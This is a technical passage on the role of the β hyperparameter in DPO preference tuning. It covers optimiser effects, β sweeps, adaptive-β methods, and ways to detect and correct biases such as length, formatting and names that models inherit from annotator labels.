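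IPO is an exception, though how it differs depends on how its loss is written. For the loss (margin − 1/(2β))², the first gradient is proportional to 1/β, so a smaller β makes the first updates larger. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* instead gives the loss as (β · margin − 1/2)², which has its minimum at the same margin but a first gradient proportional to β.

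### Why AdamW partly hides the effect

Developers usually train language models with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's gradients. If β makes all gradients ten times smaller, the estimate shrinks by the same factor and the two changes cancel.

The cancellation fails when gradients are extremely small, because AdamW adds a tiny constant, normally 0.00000001, to the number it divides by. Kruzhilov calculated the β at which this constant halves the size of the updates. At the start of training, this β was about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 0.00001 for another model on the Helpful and Harmless data. Both values fell as the gradients grew. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the policy stayed close to the reference at β = 0.000001 but clearly learned at 0.001.

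DPO runs commonly use β between 0.01 and 0.2, thousands of times higher than these thresholds. In this range, a developer using AdamW should not encounter the dead zone, and a smaller β will usually let the policy move further, as the standard description predicts. The cancellation applies only to the factor in front of the gradient, so the β inside σ still determines how soon a pair's influence fades.

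The learning rate also matters under either optimiser, as Ferrara and colleagues showed in runs with the same β. Readers can therefore infer little from a published β about how strongly a model has amplified a bias unless they also know the learning rate, optimiser and length of training.

### Losses at different values of β

The DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, but the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ in the first case and e⁵⁰ in the second. When β is very small, the loss can look almost flat even though the policy has changed a great deal. At β = 0.001, a margin of 50 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.668.

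Kruzhilov produced this situation in real training by halving the learning rate whenever he doubled β. Two UltraFeedback runs, at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02, had validation losses within 0.005 of each other after the first epoch. Yet their final KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token, and their length-controlled win rates differed by about 14 points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten. The losses matched less closely on the Helpful and Harmless data, where they differed by up to 0.03 and the training curves remained visibly separate.

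Choosing β by the lowest loss is therefore unreliable, and comparing implicit rewards can hide an inherited bias for the same reason. An implicit reward of 0.1 for answers with lists means that the policy's log-odds of using a list have risen by 10 at β = 0.01, but by 5 at β = 0.02. To compare runs with different β, developers need a measure that doesn't contain β, such as the margin itself or the KL divergence.

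Kruzhilov proposes to rewrite the loss by subtracting its starting value, log 2, and dividing by β:

L_norm = ( −log σ(β · margin) − log 2 ) / β

The gradient weight becomes σ(−β · margin), which starts at 1/2 for every β. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the margin at which training stops is then proportional to 1/β, with no dead zone or peak. Two runs with the same β · margin now also have different losses. In the UltraFeedback test, single runs at the two values of β had final training losses of −17.5 and −9.0.

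For any β above zero, the new loss has the same optimum as ordinary DPO. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the ordinary learning rate by β gives the same updates. In a comparison with eight seeds, Kruzhilov found no significant difference in benchmark scores, and he doesn't claim that the new loss produces better models than well-tuned DPO.

The reformulation lets a developer vary β without also changing the initial step size. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes minus half the margin, which never saturates, and training was less stable in that case. The single-author preprint's experiments train only small sets of added weights in models of up to four billion parameters, so they don't show how larger models or full fine-tuning would behave. The reformulation doesn't change the optimum, so it still amplifies biased labels by 1/β.

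## What experiments that vary β have found

Most DPO runs, including those that produced Zephyr and Tulu 2, have used the original default of β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues tested smaller values on the SFT models used to train those two, and on qwen2-1.5b. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In 2026, He and colleagues used the same data and benchmark to test larger values on four newer instruction-tuned models.

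| Model | Before DPO | β = 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 12.36 | 16.25 | 16.06 | 13.29 | 14.03 | – | – |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | degenerate | 7.86 | 10.46 | 9.96 | 9.38 | – | – |
| qwen2-1.5b | 4.82 | 5.52 | 4.91 | 5.89 | 5.00 | 4.75 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4.81 | – | – | – | – | 7.45 | 5.14 | 5.43 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96 | – | – | – | – | 40.59 | 41.08 | 40.58 |
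| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 13.68 | – | – | – | – | 31.26 | 32.57 | 31.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.65 | – | – | – | – | 34.80 | 34.46 | 33.55 |

The three older models did best with β at 0.01 or 0.02, well below the default. But the best value can be close to a harmful one. For tulu-2-7b, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered the score below that of the SFT model before DPO, and halving it again produced degenerate text. The smallest model also produced degenerate text, at β = 0.001.

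Many of the other differences are too small to interpret. AlpacaEval 2 has about 800 prompts, so if each comparison counts simply as a win or a loss, the standard error is about 1.3 points for a score of 15% and about 1.7 points for a score of 35%. The difference between 16.25 and 16.06 could easily be due to chance, and so could most of the variation for qwen2-1.5b, Gemma and Llama. The drop at β = 0.005 for mistral-7b is harder to attribute to chance.

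The two sweeps also overlap only at β = 0.1. This was the smallest value that He and colleagues tried, and two of the newer models did best at it, so the true optimum for those two models may be lower. Likewise, nobody tested the older models above 0.1 with their usual reference policies.

### Nursing notes and document retrieval

Different values of β have worked best on other tasks. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B Instruct to rewrite nursing notes from intensive care in a standard format. They compared three values of β by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. Perplexity was lowest at β = 0.05 (13.98), compared with 14.20 at 0.01 and 14.12 at 0.1. A model trained only with SFT, on 500 examples, had a perplexity of 15.19.

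Fan and colleagues call β = 0.05 a robust optimum because it was the only value with a statistically significant improvement over SFT. But they didn't test the three DPO models against one another. The models' perplexities differ by at most 0.22, while the standard deviation between notes was about 2.9. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a note is correct, since a fluent note can contain the wrong dose.

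A much larger β worked for Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*. Their policy was a small neural network, not a language model. It chose which passages of an insurer's rules to retrieve, and when to stop, before a decision on whether to cover a medical procedure. They tried β values of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 and selected 3.0. The resulting policy led to the correct decision 92% of the time.

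This is consistent with the smaller values for language models, because the margins can differ in scale. Sharifullin and colleagues compared single actions, each chosen from 11 options, so each log-ratio had one term. A language model's log-ratio is a sum over perhaps hundreds of tokens and can become much larger.

### Longer answers at small β

To see how a small β changes a model's outputs, Liu and colleagues measured each token's average change in log-probability from the reference policy to the trained mistral-7b on validation data. Most tokens became less probable, and a few changed far more than the rest. These extreme changes were more common at smaller β.

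The end-of-sequence token, which ends a response, lost more probability than any other token that occurred at least 100 times. It lost more at smaller β, and the answers generally became longer. A likely reason is that UltraFeedback's rejected responses are shorter on average. Training on a preference pair makes the token more probable at the end of the chosen response and less probable at the end of the rejected one, so training on these pairs discourages the model from stopping early.

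A modest drop in the log-odds of stopping can make answers much longer. If a model has a 20% chance of stopping after each paragraph, its answers average five paragraphs. If training lowers the log-odds of stopping by 1, that chance falls to about 8% and the average rises to about 12 paragraphs.

Liu and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on whole responses does not effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens. KL divergence averages log-ratios over what the trained policy produces, so a token it almost never produces contributes very little, even if the token's log-ratio is hugely negative. If the reference policy ends the response with probability 20% at some position and the trained policy almost never does, the KL divergence at that position is only log(1/0.8), or about 0.22. With β = 0.01, the penalty in the RLHF objective for removing this chance to stop would be about 0.002.

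The scores reported by He and colleagues may reflect the same effect. For Gemma and Mistral, the raw win rate was highest at β = 0.1, but the length-controlled win rate was highest at 0.3. This would happen if the smaller β produced longer answers and the judge rewarded their length. But Llama showed the opposite pattern, and all these differences are small.

### When further optimisation lowers quality

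Over-optimisation occurs when a policy keeps improving on the reward it is trained on while its answers get worse. In DPO, that reward is implicit and only estimates what annotators want. A small β allows the policy to move far from the reference and exploit errors in that estimate.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments with mistral-7b, the benchmark score rose from 14.03 to 16.25 as β fell from 0.1 to 0.01, then dropped to 12.36 at 0.005, the lowest score of any trained version. But the implicit reward ranked validation pairs most accurately at 0.005. A developer who chose β by that accuracy would therefore have picked the worst of the five models.

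The sweep's results don't include KL divergence, so they show that quality rises and then falls as β gets smaller, but not whether the fall comes from the policy's distance from the reference. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate diverge when the policy is far from the reference, which links the decline more directly to distance. Quality can also peak early within a single run, as it did in one of Park and colleagues' experiments.

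Stopping early seems to make little difference at β = 0.1, although it should help for the reasons above. Zephyr's developers noticed overfitting but saw no harm from it, and used the final checkpoint after three epochs. Liu and colleagues followed the same recipe but chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. At β = 0.1, one of their models scored 14.03, compared with 13.42 for Zephyr, and the other scored 9.38, compared with 9.20 for the corresponding Tulu 2 model. Selecting by validation loss also didn't prevent the failures at smaller β.

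### Why the best β depends on the pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, found that the best β depends on how much the two responses in a pair differ. They used two versions of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs, whose responses are often similar in quality. For the "high gap" version, they replaced each rejected response with one generated by an SFT version of Pythia 2.8B. These replacements were usually much worse than the chosen responses.

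On the low-gap pairs, where the two responses are similar, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate of Pythia 1.4B from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, where the responses are easy to tell apart, a larger β improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that similar responses are informative and justify the large updates that a small β allows, while a small β leads to overfitting on high-gap pairs.

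Pan and colleagues' formula for the DPO optimum, which raises the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies to the power 1/β, suggests a more precise explanation. In the high-gap data, the rejected responses resemble the reference policy's output. If the two have the same distribution, the optimal policy at β = 1 matches the distribution of chosen responses. At any smaller β, the optimal policy exaggerates the differences between the chosen responses and the reference policy's output.

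Suppose 20% of the rejected responses contain a list, and so do 20% of the reference policy's responses. The table shows how often the optimal policy would use lists if the chosen and rejected responses differed only in how often they contained lists.

| Chosen responses with a list | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 | Policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (small difference) | 22% | 24% | 46% |
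| 60% (large difference) | 60% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The policy barely changes without a small β when the chosen and rejected responses differ little, but a small β pushes it far beyond the chosen responses if the difference is large. This holds for both useful and spurious features, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of quality. In the high-gap data, the chosen and rejected responses came from different sources, and style could also distinguish them.

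### Adjusting β during training

A real dataset may contain both kinds of pair, so Wu and colleagues change β for every batch, the group of pairs used in one update. They measure the gap by M, the difference in implicit reward between the chosen and rejected responses, and set

β = β₀ · [ 1 + α · (average M in the batch − M₀) ]

Here β₀ is the usual value, 0.1, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. M₀ is a running average of M that moves a tenth of the way toward each batch's average. Suppose M₀ is 0.5, α is 0.6 and the next batch has an average M of 1.0. M₀ first rises to 0.55, and β becomes 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.55)) = 0.127. If the batch average were 0 instead, M₀ would fall to 0.45 and β would be 0.073.

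The method also drops 20% of the pairs in each batch, mainly those whose M is far from M₀. Wu and colleagues consider pairs with a very high M uninformative and think those with a very low M may be mislabelled. The table shows how the changes, separately and together, affect the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2% | 51.5% |
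| Changing β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Dropping pairs only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Changing β helped the larger model more, while most of the smaller model's gain came from dropping pairs. Wu and colleagues also report that the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.4% to 43.4%.

The experiments don't show how this affects an inherited bias. M depends on what the policy has already learned as well as on how different the responses are. Once a policy has learned to prefer long answers, a pair in which a good short answer is preferred to a long one can have a strongly negative M. The method may discard that pair as a labelling error, even though it could correct the bias.

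### A separate β for each pair

Wu and colleagues also applied their formula to each pair separately, which made training unstable. On a dataset with 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 34.9% with one β per batch and only 16.8% with one β per pair. Outliers received extreme values of β, which pushed their reward differences further from the average.

He and colleagues avoid this feedback by fixing the value for each pair before training. In their method, SP²DPO, three language models rate the size of the difference between the responses and their confidence that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score g, and

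β = 0.03 + 0.27 · g

Each of the three models judges the pair under three differently worded prompts, and the final β averages the three models' results. In one pair, a user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen response warns against it, and the rejected one suggests wildlife parks and zoos. This pair received a β of about 0.26. Another pair, consisting of two acceptable rewrites of one sentence that differed mainly in style, received about 0.07.

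Both methods assign a larger β to pairs with larger gaps, but for opposite reasons. Wu and colleagues want more cautious updates on those pairs, whereas He and colleagues want stronger ones. The gradient weight accounts for both descriptions. When training starts, the weight is 0.13 for the vulture pair and 0.035 for the style pair. The weights are equal if both margins reach about 9, and at larger margins the style pair has the larger weight. If annotators were equally consistent about both pairs, the optimal margin for the style pair would be nearly four times that for the vulture pair. A low β therefore weakens a stylistic preference early in training but doesn't limit how strong it can become later.

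SP²DPO's gains over a well-chosen fixed β are doubtful. He and colleagues report that it beat the best fixed β on two of four models, but they compared the best of at least 13 versions of SP²DPO with the best of only three fixed values, and they used the same benchmark to select and to evaluate. The combined version with all three annotating models, which they recommend as a default, scored slightly below the best fixed β on all three models they tested it on. However, it beat random values of β between 0.03 and 0.3 on all three by 0.8 to 2.2 points, so the ratings probably carry some useful information.

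### How far the sweeps can be compared

The studies differ in much more than β, as the next table shows.

| Study | Model and data | β tested | Training | Measure | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three SFT models, UltraFeedback | 0.005 to 0.1 (one also at 0.001) | 3 epochs, linearly declining learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.01 or 0.02 |
| He and colleagues | Four instruction-trained models, UltraFeedback | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 epoch, LoRA, AdamW | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.1 or 0.3 |
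| Wu and colleagues | Pythia, Helpful and Harmless | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1 epoch, Adam, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | GPT-4's preference | Lower for small gaps, higher for large ones |
| Fan and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct, nursing notes | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 1 epoch, AdamW, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Perplexity | 0.05 |
| Sharifullin and colleagues | Small network, retrieval decisions | 0.5, 1.0, 3.0 | 2,000 epochs, Adam, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | Correct decisions and retrieval steps | 3.0 |

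None of these studies describes retuning the learning rate for each β, although the two together determine how far the policy moves. A sweep at one learning rate can show which β works best with that recipe, but not whether the same value would be best with another. For example, a lower learning rate or shorter training might have prevented the degenerate text at β = 0.005.

The best β may also depend on the starting model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small β helps because the SFT model has to move away from its old behaviour to improve. Instruction-trained models might need to move less, which would fit the larger values He and colleagues found. But Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 gained almost 19 points at β = 0.3, so a large β doesn't necessarily prevent a large improvement.

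Length is the only inherited bias that these sweeps measured as β changed. They did not count headings or lists, test for agreement with false claims, or compare names in signatures. Ferrara and colleagues did measure names, but only at β = 0.1. The prediction that a spurious preference grows in proportion to 1/β therefore comes from theory, with experimental support mainly from answer length.

Benchmark scores can hide a bias inherited from the preference data. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a later version of GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2. If both favour bold text, a smaller β could make the policy use more of it and so raise its score. Length control corrects only for the length of the answers, so part of the apparent benefit of a small β could come from formatting.

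## How to detect an inherited bias

Benchmark scores can hide an inherited bias, so detecting one requires tests for particular attributes. Developers can run some of these tests on the preference labels before training, but others only on the finished policy.

### Counting wins for a named attribute

The simplest test requires an attribute that a program can detect in a response, such as a heading. An auditor keeps only the pairs in which exactly one response has the attribute and counts that response's wins (w) and losses (l). The log-odds of winning are log(w/l), with a standard error of about √(1/w + 1/l) if the judgments are independent.

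This raw count can overstate or understate a bias. If answers with headings also tend to be better, some of their wins reflect quality rather than a preference for headings. Differences in quality can also hide part of a bias. In Signed-UltraFeedback, the corpus of signed answers with simulated annotators, women's names won with a log-odds of 0.95 on pairs that differed only in the name. When Ferrara and colleagues counted every pair with a woman's name on one side only, the figure was 0.71, because many of those pairs also differed in quality, which often decided the vote regardless of the name.

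A single count for all annotators can also hide disagreement among them. The log-odds for black-coded names were 0.70 overall, but 2.30 and 0.88 in two groups of annotators and −0.37 in the third. If a dataset identifies its annotators, the count is worth repeating for each group.

### Separating the attribute from quality

In an example with invented numbers, an auditor finds 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer has headings, and that answer won 620 times. To see how much of this raw count reflects quality, the auditor strips out the headings and asks experts which answer has the better content.

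| Experts' verdict on the answer that had headings | Pairs | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better content | 600 | 439 | 73.2% | 1.00 |
| Equal content | 200 | 110 | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Worse content | 200 | 71 | 35.5% | −0.60 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 620 | 62.0% | 0.49 |

The pairs with equal content are matched on quality, and there the log-odds are only 0.20. But the standard error for these 200 pairs is 0.14, so the result could be chance. A logistic regression uses all 1,000 pairs by fitting

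log-odds of a win for the answer with headings = b + q · s

where s is 1, 0 or −1 for better, equal or worse content. The fit gives q = 0.80 and b = 0.20, now with a standard error of about 0.07. The annotators do lean toward headings, but less than half as strongly as the raw count suggests. The difference matters because, at β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of using a heading would grow by a factor of about 7 for a log-odds of 0.20 and about 130 for 0.49.

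The correction depends on an accurate measure of quality. If the experts had seen the headings and liked them, they would have rated more of those answers as better, and the regression would have counted part of the bias as quality. The same applies to an AI judge that supplies the quality scores. Two versions of the same response are more closely matched, but someone has to label them. This is easy when the annotator was a language model, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-4 Turbo, but with human annotators it means collecting new judgments from people.

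### Finding attributes nobody named

An audit of this kind finds only the biases that someone thought to look for. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead has a language model read a pair and its label and suggest principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges near-duplicates, then has a model apply each remaining principle to many pairs and counts how often the result matches the real label. The principles that match best form the final list.

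To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 preference pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. Choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched people's choices about 57% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. Choosing the response with a numbered list matched 73% of the time in AlpacaEval's human labels and 72% in PRISM, although this principle applied to far fewer pairs. PRISM's annotators often favoured neutral responses, while Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject them.

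These figures don't control for quality, and they depend on what the testing model labels as too long. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also warns that several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well, and that annotators may not have used any of the principles. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a flat list under-specifies the problem. For example, a list might favour both brevity and detail without settling which takes priority when they conflict. *Democratic ICAI* tries to capture more of the reasoning behind each choice by having simulated personas debate it.

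In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the responses rather than from proposed explanations. They convert both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then represents each difference using about 4 active features out of 32. A language model names each feature after reading five pairs in which it is strong. They keep the name only if it correctly predicts which response in other pairs has more of the feature. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects the label, controlling for the difference in length.

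The features can be informative even before anyone collects labels, because labels can't show a preference about something on which the responses never differ. PRISM's responses, which came from 21 models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses, which came from one model and were meant to express diverse values, differed more in content.

The table gives some of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found across seven datasets.

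| Dataset | Feature of the response | Pairs with the feature | Change in predicted win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | 45% | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | 13% | −34 |
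| Reddit comments | Uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |

Few auditors would have thought to check Community Alignment for a bias against sustainability. Three quarters of its annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic probably doesn't explain the bias. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. A model trained on these labels could still learn to avoid the topic when it is relevant.

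The method recovers much, but not all, of the information in the labels. The features predicted labels with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data and 0.5 for guessing. On a subset of Community Alignment where annotators had explained their choices, at least one of a pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. Movva and colleagues also report that their method found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which missed Chatbot Arena voters' preference against refusals.

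Their regression controls for length but not for correctness. They removed questions with objectively right answers because embeddings probably don't represent whether an answer is right. The 19 points for Markdown may therefore include some real differences in quality. Automatic discovery works best as a source of candidate biases to test with the more careful comparison above.

### Comparing the policy with its reference

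The most direct test after training is to give the policy and its reference the same new prompts and compare how often the attribute appears in each model's responses.

The comparison needs a correction for length if DPO has also made answers longer, since longer answers have more room for formatting. Ferrara and colleagues sorted the reference policy's answers into five length groups, then reweighted the trained policy's answers to match that mix of lengths before computing their Markdown rate.

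Sampled answers can also misrepresent what a policy has learned. On Signed-UltraFeedback, DPO raised the share of answers signed with a black-coded name from 70% to 85%. But when Ferrara and colleagues randomly relabelled which of the 89 names counted as black-coded, the rise was at least as large 22% of the time. Three names accounted for most of the signatures, so the result depended heavily on how those three were classified. Sampling also hid the difference between a model that gave women's names a probability of 0.85 and one that gave them 0.96, because both used women's names in nearly every sampled signature.

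When an attribute appears at a known place, it's more reliable to read the probabilities directly, as Ferrara and colleagues did for the names. This is harder for Markdown, which can appear anywhere in an answer.

### Editing one attribute

A counterfactual edit changes only one attribute of a response. The difference in implicit reward between the original and edited versions shows what the policy learned about that attribute from DPO. Suppose one version of an answer ends with "Emily Miller" and the other with "Greg Miller". The numbers below are invented.

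| Signature | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, after DPO | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | −4.0 | −2.1 | +1.9 |
| Greg | −3.8 | −5.3 | −1.5 |

The log-ratios differ by 3.4, so DPO has multiplied the odds of Emily against Greg by about 30. At β = 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.34, which Ferrara and colleagues call the policy's tilt toward the attribute. The reference favoured Greg by 0.2 in log-odds, so the trained policy favours Emily by 3.2.

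Averaging the tilt over many prompts gives the direction of the bias, but tilts of +0.3 on maths problems and −0.3 on coding tasks would cancel. Moya and colleagues instead average the squared difference, which is 0.09 in this example and zero only if no edit changes the implicit reward. They compute it on held-out pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features.

The position of the edit matters because a language model predicts each token from the text before it. Changing a signature at the end leaves the log-ratios of all earlier tokens unchanged, so they cancel exactly in the difference. Removing a heading at the start changes the context for every later token, so the difference includes many small effects that may have little to do with headings. Some edits can also leave text that neither model would normally write.

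### The held-out gap

The held-out gap, used above for length, requires no edits and works for any attribute a program can measure. An auditor sets aside some judged pairs before training, splits them by whether the two responses differ in the attribute, and measures how much more accurately the implicit reward predicts the annotators' choices on the pairs that differ.

The test needs enough pairs of both kinds. In MultiPref, the two responses differ in length in 99.5% of pairs, so counting any difference would leave almost no pairs for comparison. This is one reason Ferrara and colleagues define a long response more strictly.

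A rate and a gap can give different results, as with plain DPO on MultiPref, which hardly changed how often the policies used Markdown. The ranges are 95% intervals over three runs.

| Model | Markdown rate, reference | Markdown rate, after DPO | Held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.583 | 0.618 ± 0.053 | 0.066 ± 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.567 ± 0.034 | 0.067 ± 0.016 |

Both gaps are clearly above zero, so the implicit reward predicted the annotators' votes nearly seven percentage points more accurately when the responses differed in formatting. The rate alone shows no learned preference for Markdown in either model, perhaps partly because it only records whether an answer contains any Markdown. An answer that goes from one bold word to ten headings still counts once.

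Ferrara and colleagues take the gap as evidence that DPO absorbed the formatting bias. It could also partly reflect the policy's preference for length, since formatted answers may often be longer. That would help explain why, in their own results, R-DPO changed the 0.5B model's formatting gap from 0.066 to −0.039, even though it penalizes length and not formatting. Comparing only pairs of similar length would help separate the two preferences. A gap can also appear without any bias if pairs that differ in an attribute happen to have clearer differences in quality.

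The gap is also limited because it uses a fixed set of responses that the trained policy might never write. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed only on such a set can establish whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another attribute or went too far. They recommend also measuring several attributes in the policy's own answers. A developer checking for a length bias would therefore also track attributes such as formatting, expressed confidence and agreement with the user.

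### How reliable the implicit reward is

Edits and held-out gaps both assume that the implicit reward is informative about responses outside the training data. It can rank new pairs from a familiar source well. The 7B models that Liu and colleagues trained ranked 72% to 78% of UltraFeedback's validation pairs correctly.

The implicit reward did much worse on MultiPref. In an earlier set of runs with the 0.5B model, Ferrara and colleagues found that it predicted 64.0% of held-out votes when one response was markedly longer, but only 52.1% when the lengths were closer. If the held-out votes resemble the whole dataset, the second figure is based on about 1,250 judgments and has a margin of error of nearly three points, so those predictions may be no better than guessing. The reward can reveal a preference for length, but it would be a poor measure of quality.

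An explicit reward model might do better, but Ferrara and colleagues didn't train one on the same votes. The reward models of Movva and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 0.766 on unseen pairs, but they used a larger network and different datasets, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Neither result measures how accuracy changes on responses unlike the training data.

The implicit reward calls for more caution on unfamiliar text because it sums over many tokens that have nothing to do with why annotators preferred a response, and on the policy's own answers it tends to grow with length. But an explicit reward model can also fail on unfamiliar text, and its score doesn't show what the trained policy has learned. The implicit reward is therefore still the relevant quantity for auditing a DPO model, and it is more useful for comparing a response with a slightly edited version of it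 than for comparing unrelated responses.

### What votes cannot settle

All of these tests detect a preference for an attribute, but they don't show whether that preference is a bias. Ferrara and colleagues proved in 2026 that this can't be determined from votes alone.

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, compare many pairs of answers that differ only in whether they have headings. Ana chooses the answer with headings 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1.0. Ben chooses it 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.4. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, each log-odds is the sum of the real value of headings and the annotator's bias. The table lists four ways to divide these sums. The last column shows what DPO at β = 0.1 would do at the optimum if it learned only the real value.

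| Real value of headings | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Predicted votes, Ana and Ben | Factor for the policy's odds of using headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 73%, 60% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 73%, 60% | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 73%, 60% | about 1,100 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −0.6 | 73%, 60% | about 22,000 |

Every row predicts the same votes, so a million more judgments from Ana and Ben wouldn't help us choose between the rows, even though the rows lead to very different policies. The votes do show that Ana leans toward headings by 0.6 more than Ben does.

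The theorem extends this to any number of annotators and any reward function. If some set of rewards and biases fits the votes as well as possible, adding a constant c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every annotator's bias gives an equally good fit. The only other changes that preserve the fit are those that change the reward equally for both responses in every compared pair, which DPO can't detect either. The votes therefore determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average. Because the proof allows any reward function, using an explicit reward model wouldn't determine the average either.

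The proof relies on everyone who judges a pair seeing the same two responses. If a new explanation raises the reward of the response with the attribute by c relative to the other, the bias of every annotator who judged that pair must fall by c to keep the predicted votes unchanged. If a chain of such shared pairs links all the annotators, their biases all shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Without such a chain, even relative biases can be unclear. For example, if Ana judged only coding answers and Ben only medical ones, Ana might seem to favor headings more than Ben because headings are more useful in code.

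In practice, the relative biases can be estimated only approximately. Ferrara and colleagues estimated them for the 60 simulated annotators from about 400 judgments each, and the results correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. For race, the estimates averaged 1.90, 0.83 and −0.22 in the three groups, compared with planted values of 2.62, 1.11 and −0.34. The groups were in the right order, but the estimated gap between the two most opposed groups was too small, at 2.12 instead of 2.96.

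Determining the shared level requires information from outside the votes. Knowing that Ben has no bias toward headings would be enough, because only the second row of the table would then fit. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, but they haven't tried it, and finding such people may be difficult. Asking annotators for their reasons is less reliable because people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately, as Movva and colleagues note.

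An experiment could test whether headings help readers find information faster or make fewer mistakes, though someone would still have to decide how much reward that benefit deserves. No experiment is needed for a name in a signature, because developers can decide that it adds nothing to the quality of an answer. Its real value is then zero, and the whole shared preference is a bias.

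## How well inherited biases can be removed

Developers can correct an inherited bias by changing the DPO loss or by changing the preference pairs. Either way, they need information that the labels don't contain, such as which attribute to correct or which responses are equally good. The evidence for most corrections is still limited, because researchers have mostly tested them on models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and have often simulated the biases or used a single reward model to measure quality.

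### A bias term in the loss

Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method that Ferrara and colleagues proposed, gives the annotators' leaning its own place in the loss. The developer declares an attribute that a program can detect, such as a heading. For a pair that annotator k judged, the loss is

L = −log σ( β · margin + b_k )

The term b_k equals θ_k if only the chosen response has the attribute, −θ_k if only the rejected one has it, and zero otherwise. Here θ_k is the annotator's bias in log-odds, which training estimates along with the policy. If every θ_k is zero, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

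The extra term changes a pair's gradient weight from β · σ(−β · margin) to β · σ(−β · margin − b_k). The table shows the weights at a margin of zero, with β = 0.1 and an estimated bias of 1 toward headings.

| Pair | Weight in DPO | Weight in BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen response has headings | 0.050 | 0.027 |
| Both responses have headings, or neither does | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Only the rejected response has headings | 0.050 | 0.073 |

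A bias of 1 means that headings win 73% of otherwise equal pairs. In BA-DPO, the wins push the policy toward headings with an average weight of 0.73 × 0.027 ≈ 0.02 per pair, and the losses push it away with 0.27 × 0.073 ≈ 0.02. These cancel, so the pairs have no net effect on the policy's use of headings. In DPO, the wins outweigh the losses by 0.023 per pair.

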